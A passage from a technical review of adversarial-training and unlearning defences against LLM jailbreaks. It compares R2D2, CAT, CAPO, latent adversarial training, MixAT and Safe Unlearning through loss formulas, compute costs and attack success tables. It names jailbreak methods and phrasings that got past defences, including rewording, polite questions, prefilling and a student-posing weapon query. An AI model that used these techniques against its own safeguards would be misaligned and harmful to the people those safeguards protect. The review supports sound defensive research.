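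R2D2 trains the model against weaker attacks than those used to test it. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one five-step revision of a prompt. A full GCG attack needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Even a prompt that stays in the pool for several resets gets only a fraction of that computation, and the model it targets changes in the meantime.

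R2D2 still takes much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. The rerun by Lan and colleagues took 187 GPU-hours on H100s, which are newer and faster than A100s, while 500 steps of plain fine-tuning on the same base model took about two hours on a single A800. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat and counted 6,558 times as many passes through the model as for training with away and toward losses but no attack.

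Such ratios depend heavily on the settings. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs about 166 million passes in total, but they assume 2,000 iterations and a batch size of 256. The original description has 500 iterations and eight revised cases, which gives about 10 million passes for the attacks, using their figure for passes per revision. On either estimate, the attacks account for most of the computation, which is why several groups soon developed less computationally intensive successors that perturb the model's internal numbers instead of its prompts.

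GCG also makes the finished model slow to test. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that attacking one model on 240 HarmBench behaviours would take six days on an A100, or 36 minutes per behaviour. Its main experiments use 40 behaviours, as do those of Xhonneux and colleagues. With 40 behaviours, one extra success raises the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

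### The 2024 robustness results

In the original tests, new GCG attacks optimised against the finished R2D2 model succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously the most resistant models. The detailed results differ slightly, with 5.5% across all 400 text behaviours and 6.3% on the portion reserved for testing. GCG could not reach a low loss against the R2D2 model at any number of steps tested, so it was failing at its immediate goal of making the target likely.

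However, when Lan and colleagues later reran the method with the same pool settings, training a small set of added weights, new GCG attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time after 500 steps.

Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of the open models they tested, behind Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. Their detailed results suggest it was fourth, because Llama 2 70B Chat also had a lower rate (10.4%, against 18.9% for R2D2) when averaged over the 16 text methods, counting plain requests as one method. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

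The table gives attack success rates in percent across all 400 text behaviours. Zephyr 7B is a chat model built from the same Mistral base, and its developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to refuse. TAP is closely related to PAIR. In Stochastic Few-Shot, a language model writes new prompts from examples of earlier ones.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
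| None (plain request) | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| Average of all 16 methods | 62.3 | 18.9 | 8.4 |

R2D2 did better than Zephyr against every attack. However, Zephyr complied with about two-thirds of harmful requests without any attack, so some of the improvement must come from teaching the model to refuse. The comparison can't separate the effect of this teaching from that of the optimised prompts or the away loss. Separating them would require training the same base model with the same three losses on unoptimised prompts.

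The overall rates also average over large differences between kinds of request. HarmBench's text behaviours include 200 short standalone requests, 100 requests that come with a passage of context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. GCG succeeded against R2D2 on none of the standalone requests and 21% of those with context. Even without an attack, the model complied with 48% of the requests with context, compared with 1% of the standalone requests. Copyright requests lower the averages for most models, because they count as successes only if the model reproduces the text.

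### How far the robustness carried over

R2D2 mainly improved robustness to attacks that resemble GCG. Seven of the 16 methods, including GCG, optimise a string of tokens. Their average success rate was 63.0% against Zephyr and 2.7% against R2D2. For four methods that produce readable prompts (Stochastic Few-Shot, PAIR and two versions of TAP), the average fell only from 64.2% to 51.7%. Llama 2 7B Chat was more vulnerable to the first group (13.8%) than to the second (7.7%). It may have resisted readable prompts much better than R2D2 because Meta had trained it on several rounds of attacks written by people, but the two models also differ in their base model and the rest of their training.

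The gap is even wider on the 200 standalone requests. R2D2 complied with 1% of them when asked plainly and 76.5% under TAP.

This pattern is compatible with the formulas. The away loss lowers f(t | x), the probability of a particular opening after a particular prompt. If training uses only one type of prompt, the loss can fall without the opening becoming less likely after other types. An attacker can also get a harmful answer with a different opening, which the loss doesn't directly penalise.

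R2D2 also held up fairly well against AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, which are readable, so the distinction between gibberish and readable text can't alone explain the difference. The model may instead have learned to recognise the wording of the requests. GCG adds tokens to a request without rephrasing it, and the human-written jailbreaks insert it unchanged into a template, while PAIR and TAP reword it.

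Xhonneux and colleagues found some support for this when they tried the released R2D2 model. It refused harmful requests phrased as commands, such as those starting with "Tell me", but answered some of the same requests when they started with "Could you please". It also refused harmless commands. Commands are common in the datasets used for adversarial training. When they tested PAIR on 40 behaviours, its success rate was 40%, close to the original 48.0%.

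Rewording can't be the whole explanation, however. The Zero-Shot method also uses a language model to write new prompts for each behaviour, but never refines them. Its success rate was 60.0% against Zephyr and 7.2% against R2D2. R2D2 was poor at resisting attacks that search for wording that works. An attacker that can try again after a refusal needs only one phrasing that the model does not associate with its training cases.

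These results don't settle whether penalising harmful answers protects against requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. R2D2 penalised only the short openings of harmful answers to prompts from a single attack, and a loss that covered whole answers might generalise better. Mazeika and colleagues instead suggest that training may need several dissimilar attacks to produce general robustness. Each attack added to a loop like R2D2's would require more computation to search for prompts, and methods such as PAIR and TAP would also require running a second language model throughout training.

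## Attacks on embeddings and activations: CAT, CAPO and latent adversarial training

R2D2 spends almost all of its computation searching for prompts. In 2024, two groups replaced the search over words with small changes to the numbers that a model computes from a prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues alter token embeddings, the model's first representation of the prompt, and Sheshadri and colleagues also alter activations deeper in the network. These attacks need far less computation than GCG, but users can't type altered embeddings or activations, so the training is useful only if it also protects the model against text prompts.

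### Searching over numbers instead of words

A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's output changes smoothly with these numbers, so a single backward pass computes how to adjust all of them to make a chosen answer more likely.

GCG can't make that adjustment directly, because it must produce real tokens. It uses the gradient only to pick promising replacements and then runs the model on each candidate, which is why R2D2 needs so much compute.

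The attack that Xhonneux and colleagues use drops the requirement for real tokens. It adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in a harmful request x, and limits the length of each perturbation:

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Within this limit, the attack tries to make a harmful answer ŷ as likely as possible. It takes ten steps of the form

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

where f is the probability that the model assigns to the answer and α is the step size. The sign function moves every number up or down by the same amount. The whole attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes.

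The limit is necessary because an unlimited attack always succeeds. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed it, the attack could make the harmful answer almost certain on every model, including the ones they had trained to resist. The test also ruled out a known problem in which a defence looks effective only because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker. With the limit in place, the model learns to refuse anything whose embeddings lie close to those of a known harmful request.

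It isn't obvious that training against embedding attacks should help against real jailbreaks, because GCG adds a suffix of tokens and PAIR rewrites the whole request, and both produce prompts outside the region that the embedding attack searches. *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It derives a robustness bound that depends on the singular values of the model's embedding matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In its experiments, adding a term based on these values to the training loss improved the balance between robustness and usefulness.

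### The CAT loss

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method CAT, for continuous adversarial training. After each attack, the model's weights change to lower

L = 0.5 · log f(ŷ | x + δ) − 0.5 · log f(y | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

The first two terms are the away loss and the toward loss, both computed on the perturbed request. The safe answer y is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The third term is the retain loss on ordinary dialogues from UltraChat, with seven harmless examples for every harmful one. The harmful requests come from HarmBench's adversarial training data.

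The first version of the paper named the method C-AdvUL, where UL stands for unlikelihood, but its away loss is the log-probability itself, which makes it gradient ascent. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried −log(1 − p) but couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. They give no figures for those runs and don't say whether p was the probability of a token or of the whole answer, which greatly affects the size of the gradient. R2D2 used the same form and kept an MT-Bench score of 6.0, so the failure probably depended on other settings too.

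Gradient ascent needs something to stop it. In early runs, the away loss tended to dominate training, and the models that had pushed it furthest generally stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar trouble. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave each loss a cut-off c. Written as two cases, their printed formula turns the original loss L′ into

- 0.999c + 0.001L′ if L′ > c
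- L′ if L′ ≤ c

As written, the formula shrinks the gradient to a thousandth of its normal size when the away loss is above a cut-off, which is −5 in most runs. Training starts with the loss above the cut-off, so the formula would almost switch off the penalty while the harmful answer is still likely and apply it in full once the answer is very unlikely. The paper's appendix describes the opposite, a limit on how far each loss can usefully fall.

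| Away loss, log f(ŷ) | Gradient multiple, formula as printed | Gradient multiple, appendix description |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.001 | 1 |
| −6 | 1 | 0.001 |

They are very unlikely to have run the version in the second column. The same formula applies to the toward loss, with a cut-off of 0.5, and would almost switch that loss off until the refusal was already likely. The model would then barely start learning to refuse, yet the trained models clearly refuse. Reversing the inequality gives the behaviour in the third column. Lan and colleagues' rerun of R2D2 also stops the penalty below −5, not above it.

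If the losses are averaged per token, as is usual, the toward cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% per refusal token. The away cut-off is usually −5, or about 0.7% per harmful token, but for Llama 2 it is −7.5, or about 0.06%. CAT pushes at full strength until the harmful answer is rare and then nearly stops, whereas the push from unlikelihood fades gradually.

### CAPO: a preference loss without retain data

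The second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), uses the same attack but a different loss. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. The loss depends on how much the trained model f favours the refusal over the harmful answer, compared with a frozen reference model f₀:

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

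DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, although the reward shrinks as the gap grows. IPO sets a target for the gap, which serves the same purpose as CAT's cut-offs. With β = 0.25, a value used for Gemma, the loss is lowest when the gap h is 2. At that point, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it is under the reference model. If the gap grows further, the loss rises again.

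Only the model being trained receives the perturbed request, so it must favour the refusal more strongly under attack than the reference model does without one. Perturbing the reference model's input as well made training unstable in trials with DPO. Xhonneux and colleagues suspect that the unperturbed reference model gives roughly the right probabilities for the safe answer.

CAPO has no retain loss and uses no harmless data. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that comparison with the reference model is enough to keep the trained model from refusing everything.

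### How well the robustness carried over

The table gives attack success rates in percent on 40 HarmBench behaviours. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the harmful request.

| Model | Added training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
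| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robustness to embedding attacks generalised to GCG, which succeeded at most 17.5% of the time after training, even though neither CAT nor CAPO trains on GCG suffixes. AutoDAN succeeded even less often.

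The results for PAIR are much less consistent. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini, changed it only slightly on Mistral, and cut it from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr. CAT seems to share some of R2D2's weakness against attacks that keep rewording a request.

Xhonneux and colleagues compare a PAIR success rate of 10% against CAT on Zephyr with 40% against R2D2, though their detailed results give 60% for R2D2. *MixAT* later tested the released versions of both models and found the reverse, with PAIR succeeding 42.5% of the time against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. The original HarmBench figure for R2D2 was 48.0%. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, even with only 40 behaviours. The tests must have differed in attack set-up, prompting or choice of behaviours (*MixAT* left out copyright requests). Until someone tests both models under one agreed set-up, it is unclear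 which resists PAIR better.

GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on all 40 behaviours tested against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO. A sample of 40 can't establish complete robustness, because an attack that works on 7% of behaviours in general would fail on all 40 about one time in 18. The in-context attack succeeded on seven of the 40, more than it did against the same model trained with CAT.

A simple adaptive attack worked every time on the original Phi-3-Mini but never after CAT or CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues also rephrased the harmful requests politely, because they had noticed that R2D2 refused commands but answered some questions. The polite versions succeeded 52.5% of the time against Zephyr, 12.5% against R2D2 and not at all against Zephyr with CAT. On Gemma, they succeeded slightly more often after CAPO (10%) than before it (5%). The grader had wrongly marked some harmful answers as safe,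 so the true rates may be higher.

Xhonneux and colleagues looked for a more general link between embedding attacks and GCG. They trained several versions of one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with CAPO under different settings, and compared the loss that each attack could reach. The correlation was 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075. With more than a handful of models, a correlation that strong would give a much smaller p-value, so they probably used about four. A developer might reasonably use the embedding attack as a quick substitute for GCG while tuning such a model, but the PAIR results show that it can't replace tests against every jailbreak.

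### Training without the attack

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the perturbations were responsible for the gains by training with the preference loss on unperturbed requests. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of only one behaviour in each case. NPO without attacks left the rate unchanged on Gemma and lowered it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini. With the perturbations, CAPO lowered the rate by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-Mini.

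Even training with a very weak attack, which took one large step instead of ten small ones, lowered GCG's success on Gemma by 62.5 points, though it reduced the model's usefulness slightly more. Training apparently has to include requests that have been pushed towards compliance, but how well the attack optimises the push matters less.

This ablation tested two small models against GCG alone, with the kind of harmful target that GCG aims for, so it is limited evidence that penalising harmful answers does nothing without an attack. Sheshadri and colleagues penalised complete harmful answers and got a different result.

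### Attacks on activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream after the embeddings. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token, to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Sheshadri and colleagues expected its later stages to represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, such as what a request is about. Perturbing those features might produce the internal state that many different jailbreaks lead to, without anyone having to find the jailbreaks.

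They were also responding to evidence that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful capabilities without removing them. If the capability remains, an attack on the activations can elicit it directly, and training can then counter it.

In their experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate size limit at each one. They chose four evenly spaced layers after finding that attacking several usually worked better than attacking one. The attack adjusts all four perturbations together. It perturbs only the positions of the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the training use different answers to the same prompt.

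The attack uses the training loss with the labels swapped, so it is optimised to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. CAT's attack is optimised only to make the harmful answer more likely. Casper and colleagues had earlier used an untargeted version, which only steers the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with the untargeted version worked about as well as training with the targeted one against some jailbreaks, and much worse against others.

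The training data also differ from CAT's. The harmful answers are complete responses sampled from Zephyr, so the away loss can apply to the later parts of an answer. The refusals come from Llama 2 7B Chat, so the model doesn't learn one fixed refusal. The retain loss trains Llama 2 on UltraChat dialogues. For Llama 3 8B, it instead penalises differences between the predictions of the trained and original models on harmless text, which generally worked better.

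The table gives their attack success rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent. Rates for the models they trained are averages over three training runs. AutoPrompt is an older automated search over tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and, in this version, adds a GCG string.

| Attack | Original model | Away and toward losses, no perturbations | Same losses with embedding and activation attacks |
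|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Here the away and toward losses, without any attack during training, cut GCG's success rate by four-fifths and prefilling's by almost three-quarters. The improvement against prefilling fits the idea that penalising the later parts of an answer helps, although no run with the toward loss alone confirms it. The results may differ from those of the CAPO ablation because of the longer harmful answers, but the two experiments also used different models and losses.

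The perturbations made the clearest difference against PAIR. Training without them left the model somewhat more vulnerable than before, while training with them reduced the attack's success rate to 3.3%.

The Llama 3 results can't separate the effects of the two kinds of perturbation, because the final column uses both. The Llama 2 results suggest that embedding attacks account for most of the gain. On the original model, PAIR succeeded 17.7% of the time and prefilling 27.7%. R2D2 reduced these rates to 6.5% and 7.3%, and training against embedding attacks reduced them to 3.0% and 4.3%. Adding activation attacks gave the best average robustness of the methods tested, but there was little room left for improvement.

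All these rates come from the StrongREJECT grader, using GPT-4o. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the successes it recorded were false positives, so the true rates may be lower, at least for these attacks. They also found a simple jailbreak in which someone posing as a student asks about the history of a weapon mentioned in class, and then how to make one. None of the automated attacks in the table works quite this way.

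Others have had trouble reproducing the results. *MixAT* tested the released Llama 3 model on 40 behaviours with seven kinds of attack and found that at least one succeeded on 40% of them. A new model trained with the published code did worse, at 67.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the method as hard to tune, with results that depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbations. They also found it unstable when combined with R2D2.

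There is little evidence that latent training removes harmful capabilities. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B to forget dangerous biology. With a −log(1 − p) type of penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding activation attacks during training lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing. They then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Accuracy rose to 63.0% for the model trained without activation attacks and 55.4% for the model trained with them. Most of the knowledge was evidently still there, though latent training made it somewhat harder to recover.

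### How much computation the methods save

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as continuous training. This is the ratio of R2D2's 165.6 million forward and backward passes to CAPO's 553,000. CAT takes 234,000 passes, so R2D2 takes about 708 times as many as CAT.

Both ratios depend on their high estimate of R2D2's compute. In the smaller run that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the attacks take about 10 million passes, around 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. The compute ratio for a single attack is 128.5, regardless of the size of the run.

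Sheshadri and colleagues report that latent training uses over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. One reason for the gap is that GCG uses almost only forward passes, which take less compute than the backward passes that make up half of a continuous attack. Counting both kinds equally therefore overstates the compute saved.

*MixAT* reports that CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes to train Zephyr on two A100s, or about 13 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for R2D2. Latent adversarial training took 1 hour 40 minutes on a single H200, a faster chip. CAT's saving over R2D2 is about tenfold, much smaller than 299-fold, but many university groups can repeat a run of that size, whereas R2D2 needs a server with eight GPUs.

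### Models that read images

An attacker can change an image much more finely than a sentence, because pixel values are close to continuous. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extended embedding attacks to models that accept images as well as text. Its method, SafeMLLM, leaves the request's embeddings unchanged. It inserts one block of adjustable embeddings before the request, where the model would receive an image, and another after it, where a GCG suffix would go. The attack can therefore imitate both a doctored image and a doctored prompt without running the image encoder or searching over tokens.

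The away loss in SafeMLLM is relative. With r for a refusal and c for a compliant opening, both conditional on the attacked request, the training adds

−log σ(log p(r) − log p(c))

to an ordinary toward loss, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This resembles DPO without a reference model. The penalty on c fades once the refusal is much more likely than the compliant opening, so the term doesn't need a cut-off. The attack uses the same pair of losses with r and c exchanged.

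Yin and colleagues tested six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, for four of their six attacks. ImgJP optimises an image, and FigStep writes the harmful request into an image.

| Attack | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| GCG | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
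| FigStep | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |

The comparison puts R2D2 and CAT at a disadvantage, because both trained only the language part of each model before Yin and colleagues connected it to the image encoder. Even so, CAT cut ImgJP's success by more than two-thirds with no images in its training. The tests didn't include PAIR or TAP, the rewording attacks that were most effective against text-only models, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence of resistance to those attacks.

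The relative penalty mattered for some models. Removing it from both the attack and the training raised ImgJP's success rate from 0% to 23% on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-v4 and to 18% on InstructBLIP. The rate stayed at 0% on LLaVA, whose language model had already had safety training. Because the ablation removed the penalty from both places at once, it can't show whether the benefit came from the stronger attack or from the penalty in training.

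### Combining rewording with continuous attacks

CAT perturbs plain harmful requests, so it is vulnerable to requests in a very different form. *MixAT* starts half of its attacks from rewritten requests. The rewrites come from PAP, which has a language model rephrase a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. The embedding attack then perturbs the rewritten version. PAP takes little enough compute to use throughout training, and the loss is essentially the same as CAT's.

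The table shows results for Zephyr 7B in percent, using the released R2D2 and CAT models. The last row gives the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 85.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
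| Human-written jailbreaks | 100.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| At least one | 100.0 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 15.0 |

R2D2 and CAT look strong against most individual attacks, but for 70% or more of the behaviours, at least one attack succeeded. MixAT reduced this to 15%, a difference far too large to be explained by the small sample. MixAT's training included PAP, so the zero in the PAP row is unsurprising. TAP and PAIR are better tests because they search for new wordings.

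*MixAT* needed both PAP rewrites and embedding attacks. Training on PAP rewrites alone left GCG's success at 55%, and at least one attack still worked on 77.5% of behaviours. Using the two kinds of attack on different batches reduced that figure to 22.5%. The attacks also had to be updated as the model changed. When *MixAT* generated all of them in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of behaviours, compared with 25% for the normal version.

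The approach also worked on models larger than those used in most of this research. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of behaviours, compared with 82.5% for CAT. Like the other methods, it made models refuse more harmless requests.

GCG remained the main weakness on Zephyr. Starting 10% of the training attacks from GCG prompts reduced GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%, and the share of behaviours with at least one success from 15% to 7.5%. But it raised training time on an H200 from about two hours to 16, even though GCG ran for only 100 steps in training, a fifth as many as in testing.

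## Penalising harmful answers without attack prompts

R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all attack the model during training. Some other defences use no attacks and train the model to give a low probability to complete harmful answers to plainly worded questions. Their developers usually call this unlearning, because it aims to remove the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. The main example, Safe Unlearning, used 100 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. It reduced the success rates of most attacks to 5% or less, even on harmful questions absent from training. However, tests of related methods suggest that most of the knowledge stays in the model.

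### Early versions

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers. They argued that developers with few resources should first stop harmful output, even if nonsense replaces it. A retain loss kept the model's predictions on ordinary questions close to the original model's. Llama 2 7B's share of harmful replies to harmful questions not used in training fell from 51.5% to 1%. Across the models they tested, most of the new replies were blank or nonsensical. The tests didn't include jailbreaks.

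A high loss on the penalised answers did not reliably show that the training had worked. When Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent alone on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss on those answers reached about 60 after roughly 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

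Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, adapted the method to jailbreaks. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which already refuses most harmful requests, and had an uncensored model write answers to 520 harmful questions. Their loss has three terms:

- The away loss is gradient ascent on the harmful answers, with random text before and after each question to imitate the clutter of a jailbreak prompt.
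- The toward loss keeps the model's refusals close to those of the original.
- The retain loss covers harmless questions about things that the harmful answers mention. Without it, a model that had unlearned bomb-making could no longer list the ordinary uses of potassium nitrate.

The away loss stops once the log-probability of the harmful answers falls below −2. The printed formula sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, but almost any long answer would have a sum below −2 before training began. The limit therefore probably applies to the average per token, where −2 corresponds to a probability of about 14% per token (a perplexity of about 7). This is a mild penalty compared with CAT's usual cut-off of about 0.7% per token.

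Lu and colleagues tested Eraser on new wordings of topics from the training questions. Persuasive rewrites (PAP) succeeded 77.0% of the time against the original model, 65.2% against CAT and 8.2% against Eraser. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks stayed about the same.

To test whether the harmful content of the penalised text mattered, they also trained with only the away loss and replaced the harmful answers with random tokens. The success rate of AIM, a popular human-written jailbreak, still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, while average benchmark accuracy dropped by 1.9 percentage points. With the other two terms restored, accuracy recovered but AIM's success rate went back up to 19.0%. With real harmful answers and all three terms, it was 0.6%. A penalty can therefore lower the attack success rate just by making the model worse at following instructions, so a low rate means little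 unless the model has kept its general ability.

### The Safe Unlearning loss

Zhang and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with an NPO-style penalty. For a harmful question x, a harmful answer y_h, a refusal y_s, and an ordinary question x′ with a helpful answer y′, the loss is

L = α · log(1 + r^β) − γ · log P(y_s | x) − log P(y′ | x′)

Here r is the harmful answer's probability divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. The three terms are the away, toward and retain losses, and α and γ are weights.

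Zhang and colleagues trained on a random half of HarmBench's 200 standalone requests and tested on the other half. They generated the harmful answers with an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B and the refusals with GPT-4o, and checked both by hand. They added 1,000 UltraChat dialogues for the retain loss. Training took about two hours on three A100s, or 6 GPU-hours, about half as long as CAT and a twentieth as long as R2D2.

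The Safe Unlearning paper compares its method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same refusals and dialogues, two versions of DPO, and two methods that act on the model's internal representations, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and Circuit Breaker. RMU trains the model to replace its activations on harmful text with a random vector. Circuit Breaker trains the model so that its representations of harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one.

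### Results on unseen questions

The table gives attack success rates in percent on the 100 test questions. "Manual" is the average over ten human-written jailbreaks. The last column is the model's perplexity on harmful answers to the test questions. The two versions of DPO differ in β, and a smaller β produces a wider gap between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer.

| Model and defence | Plain | Manual | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity |
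|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B v0.3** | | | | | | | |
| No defence | 67 | 74.2 | 94 | 87 | 73 | 92 | 1.8 |
| SFT | 34 | 27.3 | 77 | 84 | 65 | 85 | 2.0 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 7.7 | 19 | 28 | 41 | 0 | 40 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 16,700,000 |
| RMU | 2 | 14.6 | 18 | 23 | 52 | 3 | 4,580 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0 | 7.4 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 21,500 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1 | 1.7 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 763,000 |
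| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | | | |
| No defence | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.7 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 |

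Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the "no defence" models on the 1,000 harmless dialogues so that every model in the comparison had the same ordinary training. Such fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the gains over the original releases may be smaller.

The comparison between SFT and Safe Unlearning doesn't have this problem. Both use the same questions, refusals and dialogues, and the main difference is that Safe Unlearning adds the away loss. GCG's success rate on Mistral was 84% after SFT and 5% after Safe Unlearning. On Llama, it was 68% and 4%. Prefilling worked at least 85% of the time after SFT and never worked after Safe Unlearning. This is strong evidence that penalising complete harmful answers adds protection that training on refusals alone does not provide.

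PAIR remained the most effective attack against Safe Unlearning, as it often was against CAT. Safe Unlearning made Llama refuse 29.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4.0% for the undefended model.

Methods that raised the perplexity of harmful answers further generally resisted attacks better, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence must make such answers sufficiently unlikely. But the relationship is loose. On Mistral, Circuit Breaker resisted PAIR better than Safe Unlearning did, although its perplexity was 35 times lower. On Llama, DPO with a large β halved GCG's success rate while barely changing perplexity. Perplexity may also overstate how far the training generalised. The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for both training and testing, so some of the increase could come from suppressing that model's style.

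The results also held for larger models. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 53% to 1% and of prefilling attacks from 90% to zero. The tests at that size didn't include PAIR.

### The ripple effect

Zhang and colleagues call the spread to unseen questions a ripple effect. In their example, a model trained to forget how to steal also becomes unlikely to explain how to make a bomb. On Llama, the average success rate over the six attacks was 3.5% for both the training questions and the unseen ones. On Mistral, it was 3.6% for the training questions and 6.3% for the unseen ones.

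One explanation is that the model represents harmful answers in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues projected the model's last-layer activations for many questions and answers onto two dimensions. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, but adding a jailbreak prompt moved them into new ones, which would explain why SFT handles plain questions better than disguised ones. Harmful answers clustered together, apart from harmless ones, so a change that affects some of them could easily affect the rest.

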